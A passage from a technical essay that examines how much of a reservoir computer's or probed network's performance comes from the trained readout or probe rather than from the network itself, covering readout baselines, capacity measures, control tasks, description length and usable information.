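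With 100 neurons, accuracy dropped when the training set had about 100 examples and recovered as the set grew. Metzner and colleagues suspect overfitting. That seems likely, because the number of examples then roughly equals the number of weights for each output, which makes a least-squares fit especially sensitive to random variation in the data.

### Generating a sequence

The last task is the strongest case for crediting the readout. The reservoir receives one brief input and then runs by itself, while the readout has to turn the reservoir's changing states into a prescribed sequence of random numbers.

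To see why this is possible, write the reservoir's states at T successive steps as the rows of a matrix Y, with one column for each of the N neurons. Let z be the list of T target values and o the list of N readout weights. The readout produces the target exactly if

Y o = z

This is a system of T equations with N unknowns. If the rows of Y are linearly independent, meaning that no state is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every z. Independence requires at least as many neurons as time steps.

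Suppose two neurons have the states (1, 0) at the first step and (0.5, 0.5) at the second, and the target is 3 and then −1. The first step requires the first weight to be 3. The second requires 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × o₂ = −1, so the second weight, o₂, is −5. The readout could fit any other pair of targets exactly in the same way.

In the experiment, the input was a noisy version of one of three patterns, and each pattern had its own target sequence of ten steps with five numbers per step. That makes 30 states for 50 neurons, so an exact solution should exist if there is no noise. The standard reservoir scored 0.865 on the scale used for the memory task, an R² of about 0.98. Its activity returned almost to rest after a step or two, so the later states were very similar and the readout had to rely on small differences between them. Stronger connections kept the states apart for longer and raised the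 score to 0.910. Even stronger connections made the reservoir chaotic, so that similar inputs led to very different states, and the score fell to 0.643.

All the information about the target sequences is in the readout's weights. The reservoir only had to pass through distinct states in a repeatable order, a bit like a clock. It still needed recurrence to do this, because without the recurrent connections every neuron, and therefore the output, would stay constant once the input ended. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can likewise store information about its labels in its own weights.

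### Does the readout do the bulk of the computation?

In a preprint with the same title as the 2026 paper, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025) reported that in some non-trivial cases "the readout layer performs the bulk of the computation". In the 2026 abstract, they omit this claim and write that the division of labour depends strongly on the task. In the discussion, they still assign the main workload to the readout in sequence generation, and they present the patches as an extreme case against the idea that the reservoir is the central component.

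The patches show that recurrence was unnecessary, but they do not support the stronger claim, because the reservoir also contains the fixed nonlinearity. Without that nonlinearity, accuracy in the 2024 study was only 0.63, and with an untrained readout it would have been at chance. The nonlinearity and the trained readout were both necessary, so removing them one at a time cannot show how much of the accuracy each contributed, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided between its width and its height. Information processing capacity, a finer measure, can at least be used to list which functions of the input the reservoir supplies.

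The claim is more defensible if it means that everything specific to the task is in the readout. But this is true of every reservoir computer with a random reservoir, including those that couldn't do the task without the reservoir. It means that the function was chosen in the readout, but doesn't establish how much processing was needed before a weighted sum could compute it.

### Running the readout alone on real data

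One can work out what a linear readout is able to do on an artificial task, but with real data one has to run it to find out. Buckley, Schumm and colleagues (2026) did so for a physical reservoir in *Lead Zirconate Titanate Reservoir Computing for Classification of Written and Spoken Digits*. The reservoir was a 1.5-centimetre cube of piezoelectric ceramic, a material that deforms under voltage and produces a voltage when it deforms.

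They converted each handwritten digit into 1,024 black or white pixels and arranged them in a sequence. A window of eight pixels moved along the sequence, and the pixels in it set the voltages at eight contacts on the cube. They recorded up to 8,192 voltages per image at another contact. The readout was logistic regression, a linear classifier, and they trained the same classifier on the original 1,024 pixels as a baseline.

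The cube and readout together recognised 89.0% of the handwritten digits. The readout alone recognised 86.2%, or 86.6% when it received counts of the white or black pixels in each window instead of individual pixels. Adding random noise to the pixels gave 86.5%, so the cube's benefit did not come simply from making its signals noisy. For spoken digits, accuracy was 88.2% with the cube and 88.1% with the readout alone.

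Of every 1,000 handwritten digits, the readout gets 866 right by itself and the cube adds 24. This improvement is probably real, because the cube beat all three baselines at each of the three signal speeds Buckley and colleagues tried, and its gain is about twice the typical variation between test runs. But a trained convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) scored 97.4% on the same black-and-white images, so the cube closed only about 22% of the gap between the readout alone and the network. For spoken digits, the trained network reached only 90.1%, which left little room for a reservoir to help.

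Buckley and colleagues reasonably conclude that the cube must transform its input nonlinearly, because a linear transformation would not let the readout compute any new functions. But the cube also gave the readout eight times as many numbers as the baseline had. They did not compare the cube with a simulated random layer of the same width, so it remains unknown whether the ceramic does anything that an arbitrary nonlinear expansion would not. Their suggestion that reservoirs help most with tasks of intermediate difficulty fits the results, but the evidence comes from only two datasets.

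They also believe that theirs is the first physical reservoir to do better than its readout alone on the same input. They mention an earlier device that scored 88.1% on handwritten digits when its readout alone scored 88%. However, *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task* (Abreu Araujo, Riou and colleagues, 2020) had already reported such an improvement for speech. That study used 500 recordings of five women saying the digits 0 to 9. Its reservoir was a tiny magnetic oscillator, whose response at 400 successive moments took the place of 400 neurons.

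Before a recording reaches the oscillator, a filter splits it into frequency channels. Of the three filters in the table, the spectrogram is purely linear. The other two, MFCC and the cochleagram, are strongly nonlinear and common in speech recognition. MFCC takes logarithms of the energy in each frequency band, and the cochleagram imitates the inner ear.

| Filter | Readout alone | With simulated oscillator | With real oscillator |
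|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spectrogram | about 10% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| MFCC | 77.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Cochleagram | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

With the cochleagram, the readout alone could score almost as high as the 99.6% reached with the oscillator. With the linear spectrogram, the readout alone was no better than guessing. One reason is that it scores each moment of the recording separately and then averages the scores. Weighting the channels and averaging the scores are both linear, so the readout can use only the average of each channel over the whole word. The values in the linear spectrogram are positive or negative more or less arbitrarily, so they largely cancel out in that average.

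Abreu Araujo and colleagues then raised each value of the spectrogram to the power of 0.2 and retrained the readout without an oscillator, and it recognised 88% of the digits. Most of what the oscillator had contributed could therefore come from a simple fixed nonlinearity with no memory, applied before the readout. In a readout-only baseline, the filter's contribution counts towards the readout if the input is the filtered signal, and towards the reservoir if it is the raw signal.

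A baseline that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. On a harder dataset with 214 speakers and background noise, the readout with the MFCC filter averaged only about 32% accuracy, and adding a simulated oscillator raised this to 81%.

### Text

The same uncertainty affects language models built from reservoirs. In Köster and Uchida's Shakespeare test, the reservoir with a linear readout had a loss of 2.01, which is equivalent to choosing among about 7.5 equally likely characters. A nonlinear readout based on attention reduced this to about 5.6, and the transformer reached about 5.3. The attention readout therefore closed more than four fifths of the gap to the transformer.

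With about 155,000 trained weights each, the linear version had a reservoir of 2,600 neurons and the attention version had one of 160. In the attention version, a small trained network takes the reservoir's state as input and computes new readout weights at every step. Because these weights depend on the state they multiply, the readout can form products of the neurons' activities, which a linear readout cannot do. This moves much of the nonlinear processing from the fixed reservoir to the trained part of the system.

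Köster and Uchida also had the models generate text and counted how many of its seven- and eight-character sequences occurred in real Shakespeare. The attention version did about as well as the transformer, and the linear version did worst of the three. This shows that the small reservoir retained more useful information about the text than a linear readout could extract. The missing readout-only baseline might have done fairly well. A linear readout on the current character alone would amount to a table of which character tends to follow which, and such a table predicts text much better than uniform guessing.

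Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, trained much larger models on about 100 million words. They tested grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is correct, so guessing would score 50%. A reservoir of 65,536 units chose the correct sentence in 60.5% of the pairs, compared with 58.7% for a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture trained on the same text.

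This does not mean that a random network is as good as a trained one. Each model went through the text only once, which was probably far too little for the transformer. OpenAI's own GPT-2, with much more training, scored 82.2%. An LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal connections are trained, may be a fairer comparison. It had slightly fewer trained weights than the largest reservoir model (54 million against 59 million) and scored 67.8%. Its loss on new text was also clearly lower (4.12 against 4.69). Some of that advantage may come from the LSTM's more complicated units, but the result suggests that learned recurrence works a good deal better than random recurrence for this task.

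The reservoir models were also mostly trained rather than random. The smallest has 1,024 units and scores 56.2%, and its readout accounts for 26 million of its 28 million parameters because it must score each of about 50,000 tokens. Making the reservoir 64 times larger raised the score by only about four percentage points. Some grammatical errors can be detected from two adjacent words, so a readout that receives only the current word might also do better than chance. Ueda and colleagues do not report that baseline, and without it we cannot tell how much of the 56.2% comes from the reservoir and how much from the readout.

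## How can the reservoir's share of the work be measured?

A linear readout has no memory and cannot multiply inputs together, so any past input or product of inputs that it outputs must already be in the reservoir's state. One can therefore find out what a reservoir supplies by feeding it random numbers and fitting many linear readouts to the same states, each for a different function of the past inputs. This gives a list of the functions that the reservoir makes linearly decodable.

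### Memory capacity

Jaeger proposed the first measure of this kind soon after introducing echo state networks. One drives the reservoir with independent random numbers and trains a separate readout to recover the input from k steps ago, for each k. The memory capacity is the sum of the scores,

MC = Σ R²(k)

A reservoir from which a readout can recover ten past inputs perfectly, and no others, has a memory capacity of 10. (Some researchers count the current input and others do not.)

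The memory capacity cannot exceed the number of units. For a linear reservoir with one input it has an exact value, which Verzelli, Alippi and colleagues (2021), in *Input-to-State Representation in Linear Reservoirs Dynamics*, use to compare different wirings. Let w be the input weights, W the recurrent weights and n the number of units. The memory capacity is then the number of linearly independent columns in the matrix

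[w, Ww, W²w, …, Wⁿ⁻¹w]

The first column is the trace the current input leaves on the units, the second is the trace of the previous input, and so on. If the columns are independent, the readout can separate all n traces.

Almost any random W meets this condition, but the traces fade quickly. Verzelli and colleagues calculate that in a random reservoir whose weights are scaled by a factor ρ below 1, each column is typically ρ times as long as the one before. With ρ = 0.9 and 100 units, the first column is more than 30,000 times as long as the last. Such faint traces may help explain why many published measurements for linear networks contradict the proved value, a discrepancy that *Memory of Recurrent Networks* points out.

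### Information processing capacity

Memory capacity only covers copies of past inputs. Information processing capacity, which dates from 2012, extends the idea to any function y of the past inputs:

C[y] = 1 − (least mean squared error of a linear readout) / (mean of y²)

If y averages zero, this is the R² of the best linear readout, so each capacity is a linear probe's score on inputs whose statistics the experimenter controls.

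Capacities can be added up if the targets are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two targets has an average of zero. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, such targets can be built from Legendre polynomials. The first is u and the second is (3u² − 1)/2, where subtracting 1 makes the average zero. The remaining targets are products of these polynomials applied to inputs from different times. For example, u(t−1)u(t−4) is a target of degree 2.

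The sum of the capacities cannot exceed the number of linearly independent state variables. If N units are recorded for T steps, each unit's record is a vector with T components. The weighted sums of these vectors fill a space of at most N dimensions, and C[y] is the squared cosine of the angle between the target's vector and that space. By Pythagoras's theorem, C[y] equals the sum of the squared cosines between the target's vector and a set of at most N perpendicular directions that span the space. For each direction, the squared cosines with any set of mutually perpendicular targets add up to at most 1, so the capacities add up to at most N. If the reservoir has fading memory and the set of targets is complete, the sum is exactly the number of linearly independent variables.

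In the two-ReLU example, when x1 and x2 are independent and each is +1 or −1, every function of them is a weighted sum of x1, x2, their product and a constant.

| The readout receives | C[x1] | C[x2] | C[x1x2] | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The two ReLU units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The layer makes the product decodable but, in exchange, loses half its capacity for each input. The sum x1 + x2 is also perfectly decodable from the two units, but it is not orthogonal to x1 or x2, so adding its capacity to the total would count the same capacity twice.

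The total capacity therefore does not measure how much processing a reservoir does. Fifty units that only store past inputs and fifty well-behaved tanh units both have a total capacity of 50. They differ in how much of that capacity comes from copies of past inputs and how much from squares, products and higher-degree functions.

Finite data inflates the measured capacities. With 50 units and 5,000 time steps, even a target unrelated to the state gets a capacity of about 0.01 by chance. There are 53,129 targets of degree 5 or less on the last 20 inputs, so these chance scores would add up to about 530, more than ten times the theoretical maximum. Researchers usually count only targets whose capacity exceeds a threshold, so they miss some small but real capacities.

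### Replacing the reservoir with a polynomial readout

The simplest reservoir is a delay line, a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next at every step. Suppose it has three units, holding u(t), u(t−1) and u(t−2). A linear readout recovers each of these exactly, so the total capacity is 3, all of it linear. A linear readout can't predict the product u(t)u(t−1) any better than by outputting zero every time, so the capacity for it is 0.

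A quadratic readout also receives the squares of the three inputs and their three pairwise products. It can therefore compute every quadratic function of the last three inputs, which raises the capacity from 3 to 9. The delay line has not changed, so the six new units of capacity come from the readout. Treating the squaring and multiplying as a fixed layer before a linear readout would instead credit those six units to the reservoir. The reservoir's share of the capacity therefore depends on where we decide the reservoir ends.

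Bollt (2020), in *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos*, shows that any linear reservoir amounts to a delay line in this sense. Without the tanh, the state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by W once for every step since it arrived. The output is then

y(t) = a₁u(t) + a₂u(t−1) + a₃u(t−2) + …, with aⱼ = W_out Wʲ⁻¹ W_in

This is vector autoregression, a standard method in economics that predicts the next value from a weighted sum of earlier ones. The random matrices only restrict which weights aⱼ training can produce.

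If the readout also receives the square of each unit, the model becomes a quadratic autoregression. Squaring a unit that holds au(t) + bu(t−1) gives

a²u(t)² + 2ab·u(t)u(t−1) + b²u(t−1)²

which contains the product of the two inputs as well as their squares. With enough different units, a linear readout can separate these terms. Bollt tested the models on chaotic signals. On one of them, a standard tanh reservoir forecast much better than the fully linear version, which was only reasonable over short periods. The quadratic readout made the linear reservoir's forecasts significantly better.

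*Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues, 2021) went further and left out the reservoir. It forecast the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model with three variables. The readout received 28 features: the current and previous values of each variable (6 numbers), all the squares and products of these (21) and a constant. Training on 400 time points took less than 10 milliseconds. The forecasts stayed good for about five Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. Gauthier and colleagues call this comparable to published results from optimised reservoirs with hundreds to thousands of units.

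The Lorenz system is a favourable case because the only nonlinear terms in its equations are products of two variables, so Gauthier and colleagues also tried an electronic circuit whose equations are not polynomial. A readout with 62 features, including cubic ones, forecast the circuit about as well. They left out the constant and quadratic terms because they had noticed that the circuit behaves symmetrically around zero. They therefore did some of the reservoir's work themselves when they chose the features.

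These results show that low-dimensional forecasting does not need a random recurrent network. The stored inputs provide the memory it still needs, and the polynomial terms provide the nonlinearity. The approach becomes computationally demanding for larger systems because the number of features grows rapidly with the number of delays and the polynomial degree, as *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) notes. With 100 variables instead of 3, two time points would give 20,100 quadratic terms and about 1.35 million cubic ones. A reservoir computes a fixed number of mixtures of such terms, which may be enough for the task.

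### Nonlinearity before the reservoir

An engineer can also put the nonlinearity in front of the reservoir, as with the speech filters in the magnetic oscillator experiments. Nokkala, Centrone and Arzani (2026), in *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing*, analyse systems of the form

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B g(u(t))

where g is a fixed nonlinear function of the current input and everything after it is linear. They prove that at any given delay, the reservoir's capacity for functions of that one input cannot exceed the capacity of g alone.

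Suppose g supplies u and u², which gives a capacity of 2. A linear reservoir of 50 units can carry these values forward and reach a total capacity of 50, but it can have at most 2 at each delay, so the total must be spread over at least 25 delays. The total does not show that the reservoir can never supply the cube of an earlier input or a product such as u(t−1)u(t−2). It cannot supply the product because its state is a sum of terms that each depend on a single input, and all of these terms are uncorrelated with the product.

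The theorem can also be used to detect nonlinear processing inside a reservoir. If the capacity at one delay is higher than g can account for, the reservoir cannot be linear. Nokkala and colleagues apply this test to simulated optical quantum reservoirs. A common class of optical operations acts linearly on the quantities they measure, so the capacity must stay within the limit. When they added or removed single photons, the capacity exceeded it. The capacity measurement separates the reservoir's contribution from that of the preprocessing in this case, but only because the experimenter knows what g does.

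### When the state is indispensable

Some tasks are impossible without a state that carries information forward. In *The Reservoir Attention Network*, the reservoir had a memory capacity of 17.4, and a linear readout recovered inputs from up to about 12 steps back almost perfectly. The same readout on the current input alone had a memory capacity of 0, as it must when the inputs are independent. Similarly, in the earlier test, a linear probe could read the time since the last trigger from the reservoir but hardly from the current input. Both tests used synthetic signals rather than a running transformer.

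Neither test shows whether the reservoir also transformed what it stored. Let s(t) be 1 when a trigger occurs and 0 otherwise. If at most one trigger ever falls within the stored period, the elapsed time is

1·s(t−1) + 2·s(t−2) + 3·s(t−3) + …

This is a weighted sum, so a delay line with a linear readout could compute it. If triggers are frequent, the system has to ignore all but the latest one. For example, checking that the latest trigger came two steps ago requires the product s(t−2)(1 − s(t−1))(1 − s(t)), which a linear readout cannot form. A delay-line baseline would have shown how much of the probe's success depended on such products.

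The paper also tests reservoirs attached to language models by resetting the reservoir's state between passes and changing nothing else. In one test, GPT-2 Small processed one of six secret words, and the text was then removed. The model named the word every time when the reservoir kept its state, and 17% of the time (chance) after a reset. Recall was above chance only when the model could attend to the reservoir's state as if it were extra tokens, not when the state was added to the residual stream as a single vector.

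A larger model scored 0.64 on a task that required speaking at the right time, but the same check showed that this score was not evidence of memory. The model still scored 0.64 with the reservoir reset before every pass. Most of the points were for staying silent at the other times, which the model could do without remembering anything.

### Capacity that noise can destroy

Capacity does not measure the strength of a signal. If a product is a thousand times weaker than everything else in the state, the readout can multiply it by a thousand, so its capacity may still be 1 in a simulation without noise. The circle task of Metzner and colleagues relied on a weak term of this kind.

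In *Organization of computation in reservoir computing*, Abdalla and Rontani (2026) measured how common this is. They split a reservoir's activity into uncorrelated directions and computed each direction's energy, its share of the total squared activity. They then calculated how much each direction contributes to the capacity for targets of each degree, and weighted these contributions by energy. The averages below come from 10,000 random tanh reservoirs of 50 units.

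| Degree of target | Share of capacity | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies of past inputs) | 17.8% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.07% |

More than 80% of the capacity is for nonlinear functions, but almost all of the energy goes to simple memory. When Abdalla and Rontani removed the units' random offsets, the capacity for functions of even degree vanished. This is consistent with Metzner and colleagues' finding that their reservoir failed on the circle when it had no offsets.

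Noise in the measured states affects the weak directions first. When the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise, the first three degrees stayed above the noise level. When it had only twice the power, most of the nonlinear part was far below it. Abdalla and Rontani estimated the surviving capacity by multiplying each degree's share by

E / (E + E_noise)

where E is the energy for that degree and E_noise is the energy of the noise. This is a rough penalty, and it assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Still, it makes clear why a physical reservoir may deliver much less than a simulation of it suggests. A different nonlinearity can help. Units that computed the square of a sine, without offsets, devoted less of their capacity to degree 2 (24%) but gave it about 90 times as much energy as the tanh units did.

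Ridge regression has a similar effect even without noise. Along a direction whose summed squared activity is S, the penalty λ multiplies the fit by S / (S + λ). A probe with a large λ may therefore miss a quantity that a probe with a small λ recovers from the same hidden states.

### Why the accounting does not carry over to language

The upper limit on capacity applies to a transformer too. For any fixed distribution of inputs, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a total capacity of at most 4,096 over orthogonal targets. Researchers can't use capacity to fully account for what a layer makes decodable from text, because they don't know the statistics of text and don't have a complete set of orthogonal targets for it.

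Correlation between inputs is enough to make the summed R² scores misleading. Suppose that inputs k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. A unit that holds only the current input would predict the previous one with an R² of 0.81, the one before that with an R² of 0.66, and so on. These scores add up to about 4.3, although the unit stores none of the earlier inputs. Words in a text also predict each other, in ways that are much harder to describe. If the distribution were known, a researcher could remove the overlap by subtracting from each target whatever the targets listed before it already predict, but each target's score would then depend on the order of the list.

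There are also too many targets to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a complete set of independent functions of just two tokens would have that many members. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers could account for fewer than two in a million of them, and the theory gives no reason to expect those few to be functions with names, such as "the subject is plural".

Feeding the model random, independent tokens would make the input statistics known. But the results would describe how the model processes gibberish, which may be quite different from how it processes sentences.

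In practice, researchers choose a few linguistic properties and train a probe for each. The scores still validly measure how well each property can be linearly decoded, but they cannot be added up. The properties also overlap with each other and with the identity of the words. For example, many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict it from the word's identity alone.

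## Does a probe find a quantity or learn to construct it?

A probe that tells nouns from verbs may be reading a part of speech that the network computed. It may instead identify each word and output the tag that went with it in training, or derive the tag from other information in the hidden state. All of these can give the same accuracy, so researchers have added controls that try to separate the probe's contribution from the hidden state's.

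### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise. They kept the words and the 45 part-of-speech tags of an ordinary tagging task, but gave each word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in ordinary text would teach a network these tags, so a probe has to recognise the word and recall its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so this can work well. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

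selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model with trained recurrent layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, using only 10 weighted sums of the state | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

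Replacing the linear probe with one that has 1,000 hidden units raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra flexibility went into memorising. The linear probe also memorises, recalling the random tags of most words. Dropout, the usual method of restraining probes at the time, did little to make the nonlinear tagging probes more selective, but shrinking their hidden layer worked well.

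The nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately and combined them itself. If they are right, these errors show that it was constructing some of its answers.

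The probes for real and random tags have different weights. The 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows how much a linear probe can memorise when it can't succeed any other way. The probe for real tags may have memorised much less, so the selectivity of 26.0 does not measure the network's share of the 97.2%.

Selectivity also depends on the hidden state. If one group of units identified the word and another gave its correct part of speech in context, a linear probe would do almost perfectly on both random and real tags. Its selectivity would be close to zero even though the network had already computed the part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem. Its probe is a trained prompt for the language model instead of a classifier, and it reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity of the probes compared,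 but the paper's other tests contradicted this ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. A state that makes word identity easy to read comes close to containing them.

The same dependence complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. That is plausible, but the second layer's higher selectivity only shows that memorising was harder there.

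Selectivity can also be positive when a layer hasn't made the task any easier, as the two-ReLU layer shows. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each of the four input pairs. Half of the time, the two mixed pairs get the same label, and a linear probe on a and b can fit all four labels. Otherwise it gets three right, because the layer gives both mixed pairs the same state. The probe's average accuracy on these random labels is therefore 87.5%. Its accuracy on the product is 100%, so the product's selectivity is 12.5 points. The probe has the same accuracy and selectivity when the task is to detect whether both inputs are +1, which a linear probe could already do from the raw inputs. Positive selectivity means only that the state suits the task better than it suits arbitrary labels.

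### The cost of learning the labels

A probe that memorises needs many examples and many weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this by the number of bits needed to send someone the labels when both sides already have the hidden states.

In their online code, the sender transmits a first portion of t₁ labels without any help, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that portion. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next portion, where a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until the end. The description length is

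L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | state, labels in earlier portions)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those 100 assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each remaining label, the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If a second probe assigns only 0.6, the total is 763 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, but the second would need far more labels to reach it.

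Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, puts a price on the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) + average bits for the labels

Here α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the KL term is the number of bits needed to describe the change. The two codes gave similar results. The lengths below, in thousands of bits, are from the variational code for probes with two hidden layers on ELMo.

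| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Sending the tags without using the states would take about 5.1 million bits. On layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, presumably because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on the sentence. The random tags still need a longer code. Training for the variational code also removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

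Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

The method detects memorising, but it does not detect a probe that constructs an answer by a simple rule. The readout a + b − 1 can be described with three numbers, and a probe can learn it from a handful of examples, so its description would be very short. A short description shows a simple relation between state and label, but the probe may still perform the last step of the computation.

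### What a single score combines

The ambiguity in a probe's score has an exact form. Let T be the label, R the hidden state, p(t|r) the true probability of label t given state r, and q(t|r) the probability that the probe assigns. For each example,

−log₂ q(t|r) = −log₂ p(t|r) + log₂ [p(t|r) / q(t|r)]

The average of the left side is the probe's cross-entropy. On the right, the average of the first term is the uncertainty H(T|R), which equals H(T) − I(T;R). The average of the second term is the probe's approximation error. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are all correct. So

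cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + approximation error

The label entropy H(T) depends only on the dataset, so estimating it doesn't require a network. But a probe's accuracy and cross-entropy don't determine the other two terms. Suppose a yes-or-no label is evenly split, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and a probe is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. Its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits. The state may carry 0.53 bits about the label, all of which the probe extracts, or it may carry the full bit, of which the probe misses 0.47.

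An extreme case is the product of two random inputs. A state consisting of x1 and x2 determines the product completely, but the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy still gives both answers a probability of one half, so the terms are 1 − 1 + 1. For a state unrelated to the product, they are 1 − 0 + 0. The probe's cross-entropy is 1 bit in both cases. A nonlinear probe would distinguish them, but its cross-entropy would still depend on the same two unknowns.

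Nikolaou and colleagues proved that trained and untrained transformers both keep all the information about the prompt. I(T;R) is therefore the same for both, so their probe scores can differ only because of approximation error, the term that looks like a defect of the probe. That error also includes whatever the probe failed to learn because it had too few examples.

### Information that a particular probe can use

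In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a definition of usable information that builds the limits of the probe into the quantity itself. One first chooses a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The information that this family can use is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

where H_V(T|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach from the state, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without the state. If a probe in V can output the labels' overall frequencies, H_V(T) is simply H(T), and the decomposition above gives

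I_V(R → T) = I(T;R) − smallest approximation error in V

Usable information is therefore the difference between the two terms that one score cannot separate. It doesn't separate them either, but it makes clear that the score measures their difference. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

A high value still doesn't show that the network contributed anything, since the input may have been just as usable. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a probe that receives a baseline B with one that receives both the baseline and the state:

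I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

With the raw inputs as the baseline, the two-ReLU layer gives the following values in bits, for linear probes with unlimited data.

| Target | Usable from the inputs | Usable from a and b | Added by a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product x1x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Are both inputs +1? | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Selectivity was 12.5 points for both the product and "are both inputs +1?". Conditional probing gives credit only for the product, which is the result we want.

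The answer depends on the baseline. For a language model, the natural choice is the embedding of the current word, but a state can then add usable information merely because attention has copied in the previous word. Many English words are verbs after "to" and nouns after "the", so a probe that can read both words from the state can do much of the part-of-speech tagging itself. Adding the neighbouring words to the baseline would help, but a linear probe on two words cannot form their products, so a layer that supplied only generic products would still get credit. With limited data, the measured gain from adding the state can even be negative, because the larger probe has more weights to fit.

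Both measures still use a probe trained on correct labels. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without correct labels. They trained language models further, deciding at random whether to reward each attempted solution. One version of OLMo-2 went from 13.5% correct on arithmetic problems to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs. A slightly earlier version, given the same attempts and rewards, went from 2.5% to 9.5% at most.

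The rewards contained no information about the right answers, so they could not have taught the model the task. But picking the best of 16 runs does require the answers, and the average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 points. The method also changes the network's weights, so it measures what a network could easily be changed to do rather than what a frozen network has already computed.

### Should a probe be simple?

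Most of these controls favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that there is no reason to prefer them. The approximation error in the decomposition is never negative, so H(T) minus a probe's cross-entropy can never exceed I(T;R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the state, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. They concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because insisting on a linear one gives a worse estimate for no good reason.

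This is correct advice for estimating mutual information. The reply is that mutual information is the wrong target, because networks that keep all the information in their input differ only in how accessible a quantity is. Measuring accessibility requires a limited probe.

The transformer's architecture gives a fairly good reason to limit probes to linear maps. Each attention head and each feedforward part begins by applying a linear map to the rescaled residual stream, and so does the output matrix. If a quantity is linearly decodable, the next component could in principle pick it out in one step. A linear probe is therefore a sensible test of this kind of accessibility. But its failure doesn't show that the network can't use the quantity, because a feedforward part applies a nonlinearity straight after its linear map and can use quantities that a linear probe misses.

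Hewitt and Liang's other task shows how hard it can be to interpret a nonlinear probe's higher accuracy. For each word in a sentence, the probe had to find the word it depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the states of two words together in a fixed form, found 89.0% of these words, and a probe with one hidden layer found 92.3%. The extra 3.3 points may come from grammar that ELMo represents nonlinearly. But the more flexible probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, against 82.4% for the bilinear one, so it may have built some of its extra correct answers from word identities. Its lower selectivity makes the second explanation more credible but doesn't rule out the first.

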